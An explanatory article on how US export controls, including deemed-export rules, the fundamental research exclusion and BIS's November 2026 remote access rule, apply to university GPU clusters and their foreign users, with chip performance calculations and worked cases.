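# University Research Computing and US Export Controls on AI

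## What do export controls cover, and what is a campus cluster?

Export controls are government rules on who may receive particular goods, software and technical information from a country. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. Universities own such chips and usually pool them in a campus cluster, a shared set of servers that researchers use through personal accounts. The account holders come from all over the world.

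Suppose a doctoral student in computational biology, a Chinese citizen studying in Ohio, asks the university's research computing office for 2,000 GPU-hours to train a protein-folding model. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour.) If the office agrees, has the university exported something to China? Does the answer change if the student logs in from Chengdu over the summer, or if a co-author at a university in Beijing also wants an account? The supervisor may keep a defence contractor's software on the same storage system, and somebody will want to put the trained model online.

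The law treats a machine, the technical information about it and the results of using it as different things, so these questions have different answers.

### The agencies and the licence decision

Two agencies matter most for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the technical data about them. An ordinary campus cluster falls under the EAR. The ITAR usually become relevant when researchers on a defence project want to store technical data, such as drawings of a missile component, on the cluster's shared disks.

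The EAR apply to many items outside the United States. BIS's *Guidance on reexports*, last updated in 2015, counts as "subject to the EAR" anything produced in the United States and some foreign products that contain enough controlled American content or derive from certain American technology. A US-origin item stays subject to the rules through any number of resales. The rule on foreign products matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of them from American designs. A university in Munich that buys an NVIDIA server from a German dealer can therefore own an item subject to the EAR.

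Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, its destination, the end user and the end use.

The first step is to classify the item. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods; 4A090 is the matching entry for computers that contain those chips. A D in the same position means software and an E means technology, so the know-how for making an AI chip is listed separately from the chip, under 3E001. Manufacturers normally determine the code and give it to buyers, and BIS will classify an item on request. Most everyday goods are not on the list and fall into a catch-all class called EAR99.

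The ECCN entry gives the reasons for control, and the exporter checks them against the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, where an X means the shipment needs a licence. For AI chips, the entry names groups of countries directly instead of using the chart. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there will be diverted elsewhere.

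The end user or end use can also require a licence when the destination alone would not. A physics department in Munich can receive a server full of H100s, the NVIDIA chip that many AI researchers ask for, without a licence, but the Munich office of a company headquartered in Shenzhen can't. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in those countries wherever they operate, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained after BIS issued guidance in May 2026. Exporting even an EAR99 laptop to an organisation on the Entity List, a BIS register of foreign bodies that includes some universities, usually requires a licence. An export to any recipient can also require one if the exporter knows that the item will be used in, for example, a weapons programme.

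Some transactions that need a licence qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter proceed without applying if it meets set conditions. Otherwise, BIS reviews the licence application under a stated policy. Applicants should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial" and approval under a "presumption of approval", while under case-by-case review BIS weighs each application individually. Changes to AI chip rules often alter this review policy but not the licence requirement itself.

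### Export, reexport, transfer and deemed export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". Shipping a server abroad and emailing a controlled design file abroad are both exports. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* applies to movements of items from one foreign country to another, such as a German university sending its old GPUs to a partner in Vietnam.

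PocketLaw's copy of the regulation, *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a university in Singapore buys chips for teaching and later hands them to a local company, that is an in-country transfer. The older BIS guidance describes such a transfer as a shipment or release from one person to another. The current wording is broader because a change in end use is enough, even if the machine stays in place with the same owner.

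Universities worry most about the deemed export, which happens entirely inside the United States. When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities first among the typical users of deemed export licences. US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected individuals such as refugees do not count as foreign persons, but a student on a visa does.

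The definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code but expressly leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. "Technology" in the EAR means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, as distinct from the item. The definition also requires a release, which under the regulation's text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, includes an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it. In a laboratory, that can happen through a training session or a look at a manual that contains the technology. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells researchers that foreign nationality alone doesn't create a deemed export, and that most university research involves none.

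The EAR and the ITAR also differ in how they determine a person's country. The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* points out, count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A researcher who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian under the EAR, which would cover a chip manual, but as both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR, which would cover a missile drawing. BIS's web page on deemed exports uses the looser phrase "country or countries of nationality", but the regulation is the binding text.

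Universities don't always define these terms as the regulation does. Stony Brook uses "deemed reexport" for a foreign researcher passing controlled technology to another of a different nationality. Under the regulation, a deemed reexport takes place in a foreign country, for instance when a laboratory in Toronto shows controlled source code to an Indian student. The same exchange on Stony Brook's campus would be a deemed export.

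### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of this step repeated many times. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS often equals the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

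NVIDIA, for example, lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, on the version of the chip used in large servers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the rated speed by skipping zeros when half the values in a calculation are zero. BIS counts only dense calculations, which don't skip zeros, so using NVIDIA's figure would double the TPP. In *peak FLOPS*, Lockwood calculates the dense rate from the hardware: 528 specialised cores, each doing 1,024 operations per clock cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second, give about 989.4 teraFLOPS. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,830.

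At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast as at 16, but on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. At 64 bits, the precision that much of physics and engineering relies on, it reaches only 67 teraFLOPS, for a TPP of 4,288. The rule uses the highest TPP across all bit lengths, so the H100 is rated at 15,830 even for a climate scientist who never uses the low-precision modes.

BIS controls a chip under 3A090.a, the stricter half of the entry, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test covers small chips that have a lot of computing power for their size and that a buyer could combine. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-centre chips.

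The density test came out of an early failure in the export controls. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the first rule, in 2022, applied only to chips that computed fast and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which were basically the controlled chips with slower connections. BIS revised the rule in 2023 to cover them too.

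According to that paper, no NVIDIA data-centre GPU released before 2019 meets the 2022 or 2025 thresholds, while most of those released from 2020 onwards do. The A100, released in 2020 and still common on campuses, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. A campus cluster with GPUs of different ages can therefore easily contain both controlled and uncontrolled chips.

Multiplying NVIDIA's headline figure for the H100, which assumes sparsity, by 16 gives a TPP of 31,664, double the legal value. This error would wrongly put the H100 above the limit for the more lenient review for China, which BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets at a TPP of 21,000.

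### The fundamental research exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion lets universities do much of their work with foreign students without licences. It goes back to the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American science through open publications and visiting scholars. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, said that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify federally funded research where national security requires control. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* still traces its definition of fundamental research to the directive.

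The EAR turn that policy into law. Under BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, technology or software from fundamental research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

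A project generally loses this protection if the university gives a sponsor the right to veto publication or agrees to keep foreign citizens off the team for security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without ending the protection. A project can also regain the protection once every restriction has expired. If researchers decide to keep results secret for a start-up, those results may become subject to the EAR.

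The exclusion covers the results of research but not the inputs, a limit that people on campus often miss. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, explains that controlled technology and software stay controlled when researchers use them to do the work. Equipment stays controlled as well. Anyone may read the Ohio student's findings about protein folding, but the H100s that produced them are still 3A090 chips, and shipping one to a collaborator abroad is an export even if the research is open. If a chip maker lends the group a confidential design manual, being able to publish the resulting paper doesn't remove the controls on the manual.

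### How a campus cluster works

A university builds a cluster by buying servers with central money or a research grant. On many campuses, professors also add their own machines in return for priority on them. NVIDIA sells the H100 in systems of up to eight, and a large campus may own dozens of these systems alongside ordinary servers and several older generations of GPU. The easiest time to record an ECCN is at purchase, when the university can ask the vendor for it.

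Researchers use these machines remotely. A researcher first gets an account, which usually involves sponsorship by a professor and a check against the university's sign-on system. The researcher then connects from a laptop to a login node, a small shared computer for editing files and preparing work. Unless administrators have restricted it, the login node accepts connections from another continent in much the same way as from a dormitory.

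The heavy computing happens on the compute nodes, and users get access to them through a program called a job scheduler, most commonly Slurm. The researcher writes a short script that specifies the program to run and the hardware it needs, such as four GPUs for 12 hours. The scheduler puts the request in a queue, ranks it by factors such as the group's recent usage, and starts the job when the hardware is free. It can also assign part of a chip, since an H100 can be split into up to seven separate units. The export classification applies to the whole chip, so a student using one-seventh of an H100 is still using a 3A090 item.

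Each research group gets an allocation, a budget of GPU-hours that on many campuses is free up to some level and paid for beyond it. The scheduler charges each job against the allocation and logs which account ran it, on how many GPUs and for how long. The log normally doesn't include the user's citizenship, employer or purpose. The registrar or the international office holds the citizenship record, if the university has one at all, and the purpose may appear only as a sentence in the application for computing time.

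The whole cluster shares the same storage. Users have a private home folder, project folders shared with their group, and a large scratch area for temporary files. File permissions keep groups out of each other's folders, but they are easy to set incorrectly. One wrong setting can give every account holder access to a folder of controlled source code, so the deemed export rule can matter more for the storage than for the GPUs.

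Guests also get accounts when a member of staff vouches for them. They include visiting scholars, co-authors at other universities and sometimes companies with a research contract. A guest may never visit the campus, and the university knows less about its guests than about its own students. The co-author in Beijing would have a guest account.

### The AI chip rules by date

- October 2022: BIS creates 3A090 and 4A090 and requires licences for advanced AI chips going to China.
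- October 2023: BIS drops the connection-speed test, adds performance density and widens the list of countries.
- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, adds worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under conditions.
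- May 2026: BIS confirms that firms headquartered in China and other D:5 countries need licences wherever they operate.
- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to such firms remotely, and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) sets out, formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

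## Does a foreign researcher on a US campus need a licence to use the cluster?

A foreign researcher on a US campus usually doesn't need a licence to use the cluster. A deemed export requires a release of controlled technology or source code, but a researcher who runs jobs on the cluster receives computing time and results. A licence may be needed if the researcher also receives confidential information about the hardware, or if the work is for a listed organisation or a foreign military.

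A student who submits a training job to the cluster gets back a trained model, but the H100 stays in its rack, so the university hasn't exported the chip. The student learns the chip's speed and memory capacity, which NVIDIA publishes anyway, but nothing about how to design or make one. Users receive most of the installed programs as object code, which the definition of a deemed export excludes.

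BIS has long taken a similar view of computing power, even when the user is abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the EAR don't apply to supplying computing power over a grid or the cloud. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. The remote access rule of November 2026 narrowed it for data centres that serve Chinese firms on a large scale. Logging in from another country also raises separate questions, so the case of a researcher on campus is easier.

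### What "use" technology means

In everyday English the student is using the chip. In the EAR, "use" technology is a kind of information. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, in a copy archived in 2013, define it as the specific information necessary for six things:

- operation
- installation, including on-site installation
- maintenance, including checking
- repair
- overhaul
- refurbishing

Information is "use" technology only if it covers all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A guide to submitting jobs covers operation at most, and a vendor's instructions for mounting a server in a rack cover only installation, so neither is "use" technology, even if the server contains eight H100s.

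Even a document that covered all six would be controlled only if it contained "required" technology, which the FAQs explain is the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". For an H100, the controlled level is a TPP of 4,800, so the document would have to reveal how the chip reaches that level, which instructions for replacing a failed fan don't do. If the information wouldn't let an operator copy or improve the design, and the operation isn't directly related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, BIS considers the information likely to be EAR99. A campus can normally share EAR99 information with foreign researchers without a licence.

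The University of Minnesota's *Export Controls* similarly says that controlled technology under the EAR is know-how for designing and making a listed item, and that operating or maintenance information qualifies only in rare cases involving certain military or satellite systems. The ITAR are stricter because they also control operating and maintenance information for military items. A foreign student can therefore read the manual for an H100 server but may need authorisation to read the manual for a military radar whose data the server processes.

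The six-part definition doesn't apply to information about developing or producing a chip, which the EAR control separately. If a manufacturer lends a computer architecture group its unpublished circuit designs, those files could be controlled technology even if no one learns how to repair the product. Most cluster users never see such files, but a few hardware researchers do.

### What the regulation says about AI chips

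eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* sets licence requirements for 3A090 and 4A090 items and for the related software and technology, but these requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports" (paragraph (a)(6)(iv)). A university in Ohio can therefore show a Chinese student the confidential design of an H100 AI chip without a licence, although it would need one to email the same file to Chengdu.

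This looks deliberate, because BIS wrote a different rule for some other technologies in the same section. Paragraph (a)(10) covers certain quantum items and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a newer structure for advanced chips. Its exclusion for deemed exports generally does not apply to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5, and China belongs to both. BIS made allowances for staff who already had their jobs on 6 September 2024. A Chinese student who arrived later could see the unpublished design of an existing AI chip without a licence, but might need one to see the manufacturing process for the transistors in its successor.

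The quoted wording is from the text of 8 June 2026, and the November rule amended the neighbouring paragraph (iii). BIS says that rule deals with overseas data centres, exports to countries with a high risk of diversion, chip manufacturing and the AI Diffusion Rule, and its summary mentions no change for foreign researchers in the United States. An export office should still check the current text of paragraph (iv) before it releases a design file. The wording hardly matters for someone who only runs jobs, because that involves no release that would need to be excluded.

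The exclusion is also limited to the licence requirements in paragraph (a)(6). The same file may still need a licence under anti-terrorism controls, for example, or under the rules on end users and end uses, which are in a different part of the EAR.

### Permanent residents and dual nationals

A Chinese student who obtains a green card stops being a foreign person under the EAR. The university can then share even the transistor know-how with them on campus without making a deemed export. A student who has spent ten years on work and study visas is still a foreign person.

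A second nationality or permanent residency can have a similar effect, because the EAR go by the most recent one. If a Chinese citizen later becomes a permanent resident of Canada, the special restriction on transistor know-how for people from D:1 and D:5 countries no longer applies to them. Minnesota's guidance refers to a person's "country of origin", which is looser than the regulation. Taken literally, the phrase would make this researcher Chinese under the EAR as well as the ITAR.

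A green card removes only the deemed export problem. A green card holder who sends a controlled file to Beijing is still making an ordinary export, just as a US citizen would be.

### Sanctions, listed employers and military work

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers comprehensive US sanctions on Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The sanctions restrict much of the trade and travel between the United States and these countries, but they don't bar citizens of these countries from American laboratories. The University of Minnesota says it may host students and researchers from embargoed countries without special government authorisation once they have the right visas. It must keep controlled technical information from them, as it must from other foreign visitors.

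The rules that apply to foreign researchers change when they go home. Minnesota gives the example of an Iranian engineering student. The university may teach the student and award a degree, but its laboratory may not analyse a sample that the student sends after returning to Iran. Individuals of any nationality can also be named on sanctions lists.

The Entity List applies through a researcher's employer, so a German physicist employed by a listed Chinese university can raise a problem that a Chinese physicist employed by an American university doesn't. For many listed organisations, the licence requirement covers even EAR99 items, so information that the university could show to any other visitor may need a licence if it goes to the listed employer.

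It can be hard to tell which employers the controls cover. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its end-user controls to certain affiliates of listed organisations, but in November it suspended that extension for a year (BIS, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS prolonged it. A university hosting a visitor from a company owned by a listed institution therefore has to check whether the extension is in force, as well as checking the list.

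Military and weapons work can require a licence even when neither the item nor the person's nationality would otherwise require one. If a university knows that a visitor wants its unpublished simulation code for a foreign missile programme, it may need a licence to share the code even if the code is EAR99. The ITAR also control "defence services". The University of Utah's *Information and Procedures for Export Controlled Regulations and Restrictions* warns that training or advising a foreign military can require State Department authorisation even if the instructor uses only public information. A cluster consultant who helps a visiting air force officer speed up a targeting program could therefore need authorisation without disclosing any controlled documents.

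BIS also limits what "US persons" may support, whoever owns the items involved. Berkeley Lab told its staff in a notice on the chip rules that these limits are aimed at American involvement in China's advanced semiconductor sector. Helping a foreign colleague debug a climate model is fine, but helping a Chinese factory produce advanced chips may need a licence, even if the help is only advice. For this purpose, the EAR treat anyone in the United States as a US person. A Chinese student on a visa can therefore count as a foreign person when reading a design file and as a US person when advising a chip factory in Shanghai.

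### Four cases

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student at a US university wants to train a vision model to recognise crop diseases, using eight H100s, publicly available software and photographs that the group plans to publish. The university needs no licence, because it isn't shipping a chip or releasing chip technology, and the results qualify as fundamental research. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated the chip licence requirement for entities headquartered in D:5 countries, but this doesn't change the answer because the university isn't supplying chips to a Chinese company. The university would need to reassess if the student were adapting the model to guide weapons for a foreign military, or if a defence sponsor supplied controlled images.

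An Iranian postdoc who models earthquakes on the same machines can also work without an export licence if the visa permits the job and the postdoc is not personally on a sanctions list. The postdoc's case differs from the Chinese student's if a vendor offers the group a confidential chip design. Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) removes the regional stability licence requirement for both of them, but anti-terrorism controls also apply to Iran, so the university should withhold the design from the postdoc until its export office has checked every reason for control. The university should also review the postdoc's account before any trip to Tehran, because permission to host someone in the United States doesn't cover providing services to them in Iran.

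A harder case is a visiting materials scientist who spends a year in an American laboratory while a listed Chinese university continues to pay their salary. The scholar wants to run a standard simulation package for a paper with the American host. BIS's position that computing capacity isn't subject to the EAR suggests that an account for this work needs no licence, and published software and documentation aren't subject to the EAR either. The November rule on data centres shouldn't change that, because it covers significant computing power for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s.

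The risk lies in what else the scholar receives. If the scholar is acting for the listed university, releasing unpublished technology to the scholar may count as releasing it to the employer, and the exclusion in § 742.6 doesn't remove an Entity List requirement. The salary is evidence that the scholar is acting for the employer, as is a project that the employer chose or whose results it will own. A reasonable conclusion is that the US university can open the account without a licence for publishable work with public tools, but should get one before it provides proprietary code, vendor documents or equipment that the employer's listing covers. If the scholar's role is unclear, the US university can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before it grants access.

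Finally, suppose the university employs a Chinese citizen on a work visa to run its GPU servers, and the vendor has supplied a confidential service manual that covers installation, maintenance and repair. The administrator can have the manual without a licence. The manual doesn't cover overhaul and refurbishing, so it isn't "use" technology, and it probably doesn't explain the chip's controlled performance. Even if it did, the exclusion for deemed exports would remove the AI chip licence requirement.

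That conclusion covers the documents about the AI chips and servers, but network switches and storage systems have their own classifications, so their confidential design documents need a separate check. A system administrator can usually open every folder on the cluster, including any that hold a defence project's technical data. For many administrators, this access is a bigger export control problem than anything the vendor sends. The university may have to keep that technical data on a separate system or restrict who administers the system holding it.

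### Where university guidance is more cautious

Some campus guidance would lead readers to expect that licences are needed more often than they are in these cases. Utah, for example, says that federal export rules govern which scientific instruments foreign nationals may access or use. But for an AI chip on a US campus, the deemed export rule governs the release of information and source code, and a foreign national can use the chip without receiving either.

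Stony Brook University says that access to equipment doesn't necessarily create a deemed export, but warns that operating, maintaining or repairing it may release controlled technology. Minnesota's view that information about these activities rarely counts as controlled technology is closer to BIS's six-part test. The two statements are compatible, but an export office that follows Stony Brook's wording will probably review more people.

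Berkeley Lab asks its staff to contact the export office when an activity with advanced computing chips involves China, Hong Kong, Macau or another country in Country Group D. Depending on how staff read "involves", this could include the Chinese student's crop-disease model. Contacting the office is much less work than applying for a licence, and the office may notice a confidential design file or a listed employer that a researcher would have missed.

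Universities have reasons to err on the side of caution. Utah lists fines, criminal prosecution and exclusion from federal funding among the possible consequences of a violation, and individual employees can be liable for intentional violations. But universities will find most of the real problems if they start by reviewing what a person will receive, whom they work for and what the work is for. Banning Chinese students from using H100 nodes would go well beyond § 742.6, which doesn't require a deemed export licence even for the chip's design.

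## What changes when the user logs in from abroad?

If the cluster is in the United States and the user only runs jobs, a login from abroad usually doesn't require an export licence. BIS regards computing power as a service, whereas the EAR cover goods, software and technology. This reasoning doesn't extend to downloads, because a file downloaded to a laptop in Shanghai has left the country. A cluster outside the United States may also fall under the remote access rule of November 2026, which applies when a data centre supplies Chinese organisations with the computing power of more than about 758 H100s.

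### The advisory opinions

A company that isn't sure how the EAR apply to its business can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. In January 2009, BIS answered a request about grid and cloud computing. It concluded that providing computing capacity isn't subject to the EAR, because the computers stay where they are and the provider sends the customer no item.

Under the 2009 opinion, a customer who uses a rented machine to produce controlled technical data and then sends the data abroad is the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the transaction. The provider is still responsible for anything it sends out itself, such as software to install or a controlled manual. BIS added that restrictions on helping with missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons can apply even to a provider that sends nothing.

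In January 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud company doesn't need deemed export licences for its foreign administrators who might see customers' controlled files, because the company isn't the exporter of those files. A university can't rely on this opinion as easily as a commercial provider can, because many of the files on a campus cluster come from the university's own projects and the university may be their exporter.

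BIS reaffirmed its position on computing capacity in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has reasoned similarly about software used remotely. A company can host a commercial or dual-use program on an American server and let people abroad run it without exporting the program, but only if they can't download it and don't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

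A campus cluster doesn't meet that condition automatically. Cluster users can normally copy any file their account can read, whereas a website that runs a program for its visitors keeps the program on the server. This hardly matters for the open-source tools behind most AI research, because published software is generally not subject to the EAR. For a controlled engineering package, the administrator can set file permissions that let users run the compiled program but not read or copy it.

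The opinions interpret only the EAR. US sanctions on Iran restrict services as well as goods, so a login from Tehran can violate them even if the user downloads nothing.

### How the remote access rule works

BIS can change its interpretation by regulation, and in November 2026 it partly did. Under the new section, 15 CFR 744.24, whether the chips require a licence depends on who will receive the computing power, but the section still doesn't treat computing power itself as an export.

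Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Frankfurt, which plans to rent 800 of them to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. According to Wiley, US export controls before the rule didn't bar a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would need a licence. Now the dealer needs a licence to ship the chips to Frankfurt if it knows about the rental. BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

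The rule covers the chips and computers in 3A090 and 4A090, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also covers some equipment that BIS classifies under other codes, such as encryption hardware containing an AI chip. Building a covered US-origin chip into a German server doesn't remove it from the rule, because the EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

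The licence requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out. So the Frankfurt dealer can't escape the rule by leaving the customer's plans out of the paperwork. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to check who their customers are, including any direct or indirect ownership from D:5 countries or Macau.

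The rule covers a customer if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in a D:5 country or Macau. It also covers indirect access, so a company based in Shenzhen can't avoid the rule by renting through a reseller in Dublin.

The rule also applies if the use changes later. If the Frankfurt data centre serves German carmakers for two years and then takes on the Shenzhen company, that change can require a licence. The operator has to obtain it even if it played no part in the original export. A university outside the United States that owns American chips could therefore need a licence because of a research contract it signs long after buying the machines.

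Data centres that supplied covered customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of approval or denial.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to recommend shoes without triggering the licence requirement. A Chinese university studying recommendation algorithms probably couldn't rely on the exemption, because its system wouldn't be commercial.

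The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier chip rules used "AI". BIS changed the term to follow an executive order, and "SI" has no separate technical meaning. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, but it is already in force. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that by early December some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their NVIDIA chips.

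### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

A licence is required when the computing power supplied exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Dividing that figure by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips needed to reach the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 759 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

It takes 759 H100 chips to pass the threshold, since 758 come to 11,999,140, just under it. Buying 95 of NVIDIA's eight-chip systems is enough to pass it. BIS set the threshold in computing power, so it will take fewer chips to pass it as universities buy newer, more powerful ones.

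TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. On its face, the rule would cover a customer using 759 H100s for one afternoon but not one using eight H100s all year. A university that lets guests use idle machines should therefore check the maximum number of chips guests can use at once, as well as their monthly GPU-hours.

The 12 million threshold most likely counts only the computing power supplied to covered customers, not the size of the whole site. BIS refers to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power to or for an entity" headquartered in a covered country, and Wiley applies the 12 million figure to that power. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computing for covered customers from the rest, which would be pointless if the whole site counted. *US curbs China’s remote access to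 AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a licence for any data centre that serves such customers, and its mention of the threshold could be read as referring to the whole building.

How computing power is counted makes a large difference to a university. Suppose a university in Munich owns 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 15.83 million, and lets a research group in Shanghai use up to 16 of them. The university would be over the threshold if the whole site counted, but if only the computing power supplied to the group counts, the total is 253,280, about 2% of the threshold.

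It's less clear whether the university has to count its covered customers' chips together. If 50 Chinese groups could each use 16 H100s, no single group would come close to the threshold, but together they would have 800 chips and exceed it. BIS's description refers to "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately, but its summary uses the plural "companies". The word "aggregate" could mean either a total for each customer or a total across all of them. Until BIS clarifies this, a university would be safer using the total across all of them.

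Operators must also add up computing power across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three Dutch universities could well fit that description if a single scheduler sent each job to whichever campus had free GPUs and kept copies of the data at all three. They probably wouldn't if they shared only a sign-on system and ran separate queues.

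### Is a Chinese university a "company"?

BIS uses "entity" to describe the new licence requirement and "companies" to describe the rule's purpose and later changes of use. A university isn't a company in everyday English, but it is plainly an entity in BIS's usual vocabulary, since the Entity List includes universities.

The rule's loose wording may have something to do with who wrote it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

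It is safer to infer that the rule covers Chinese universities. BIS justifies the rule by the danger that advanced models will support military and intelligence work, and a university can train such models too. An operator that relied on the word "companies" to supply a Chinese university with 1,000 H100s would be taking a serious legal risk.

Headquarters can be hard to determine too. BIS used the term in its earlier chip rules, but Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* pointed out that BIS's 2024 corrections to those rules gave no guidance on how to tell where an entity has its headquarters. Under the rule, an organisation counts as Chinese if either it or its parent is headquartered in China. Xiamen University's campus in Malaysia probably counts because its parent is in Xiamen. NYU Shanghai, which New York University founded with a Chinese partner, probably counts because it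 is based in Shanghai.

An individual student has no headquarters or parent company. A Chinese citizen enrolled at Munich who logs in from Shanghai to work on a thesis is using computing power that Munich supplies to its own student. The student's citizenship shouldn't change this, because the rule doesn't go by citizenship. But the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" an entity, so if the student interns at a Shenzhen company for the summer and trains the company's model through the Munich account, the university is indirectly supplying the company. A student could hardly reach the threshold this way, but would probably break the university's own rules.

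### Clusters inside the United States

The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, all of which involve a foreign country. When a dealer in Texas delivers H100s to a university in Ohio, the chips stay in the United States, even if the university gives someone in Shanghai an account. The rule therefore doesn't normally cover the university's cluster, although this is an inference from the definitions and BIS has not granted an explicit exemption.

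Other parts of BIS's explanation support the inference. According to the press release, the aim is to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres "in third countries", and it is the owner or operator of an "overseas data center" who must get a licence after a change of use. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If that is legal, a guest account on a campus cluster is very unlikely to be a violation.

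The main argument on the other side is the phrase "wherever located" in BIS's description. Read literally, it includes data centres in the United States, and it could matter for chips that cross a foreign border on the way there. Factories in Mexico assemble many servers for American buyers. Shipping chips subject to the EAR from Taiwan to Mexico is a reexport, so a supplier might need a licence if it knew that the finished servers would go to a Texas data centre that rents 800 H100s to a Shenzhen company. A university that buys servers for its own researchers doesn't have such a customer, so this argument should rarely affect it.

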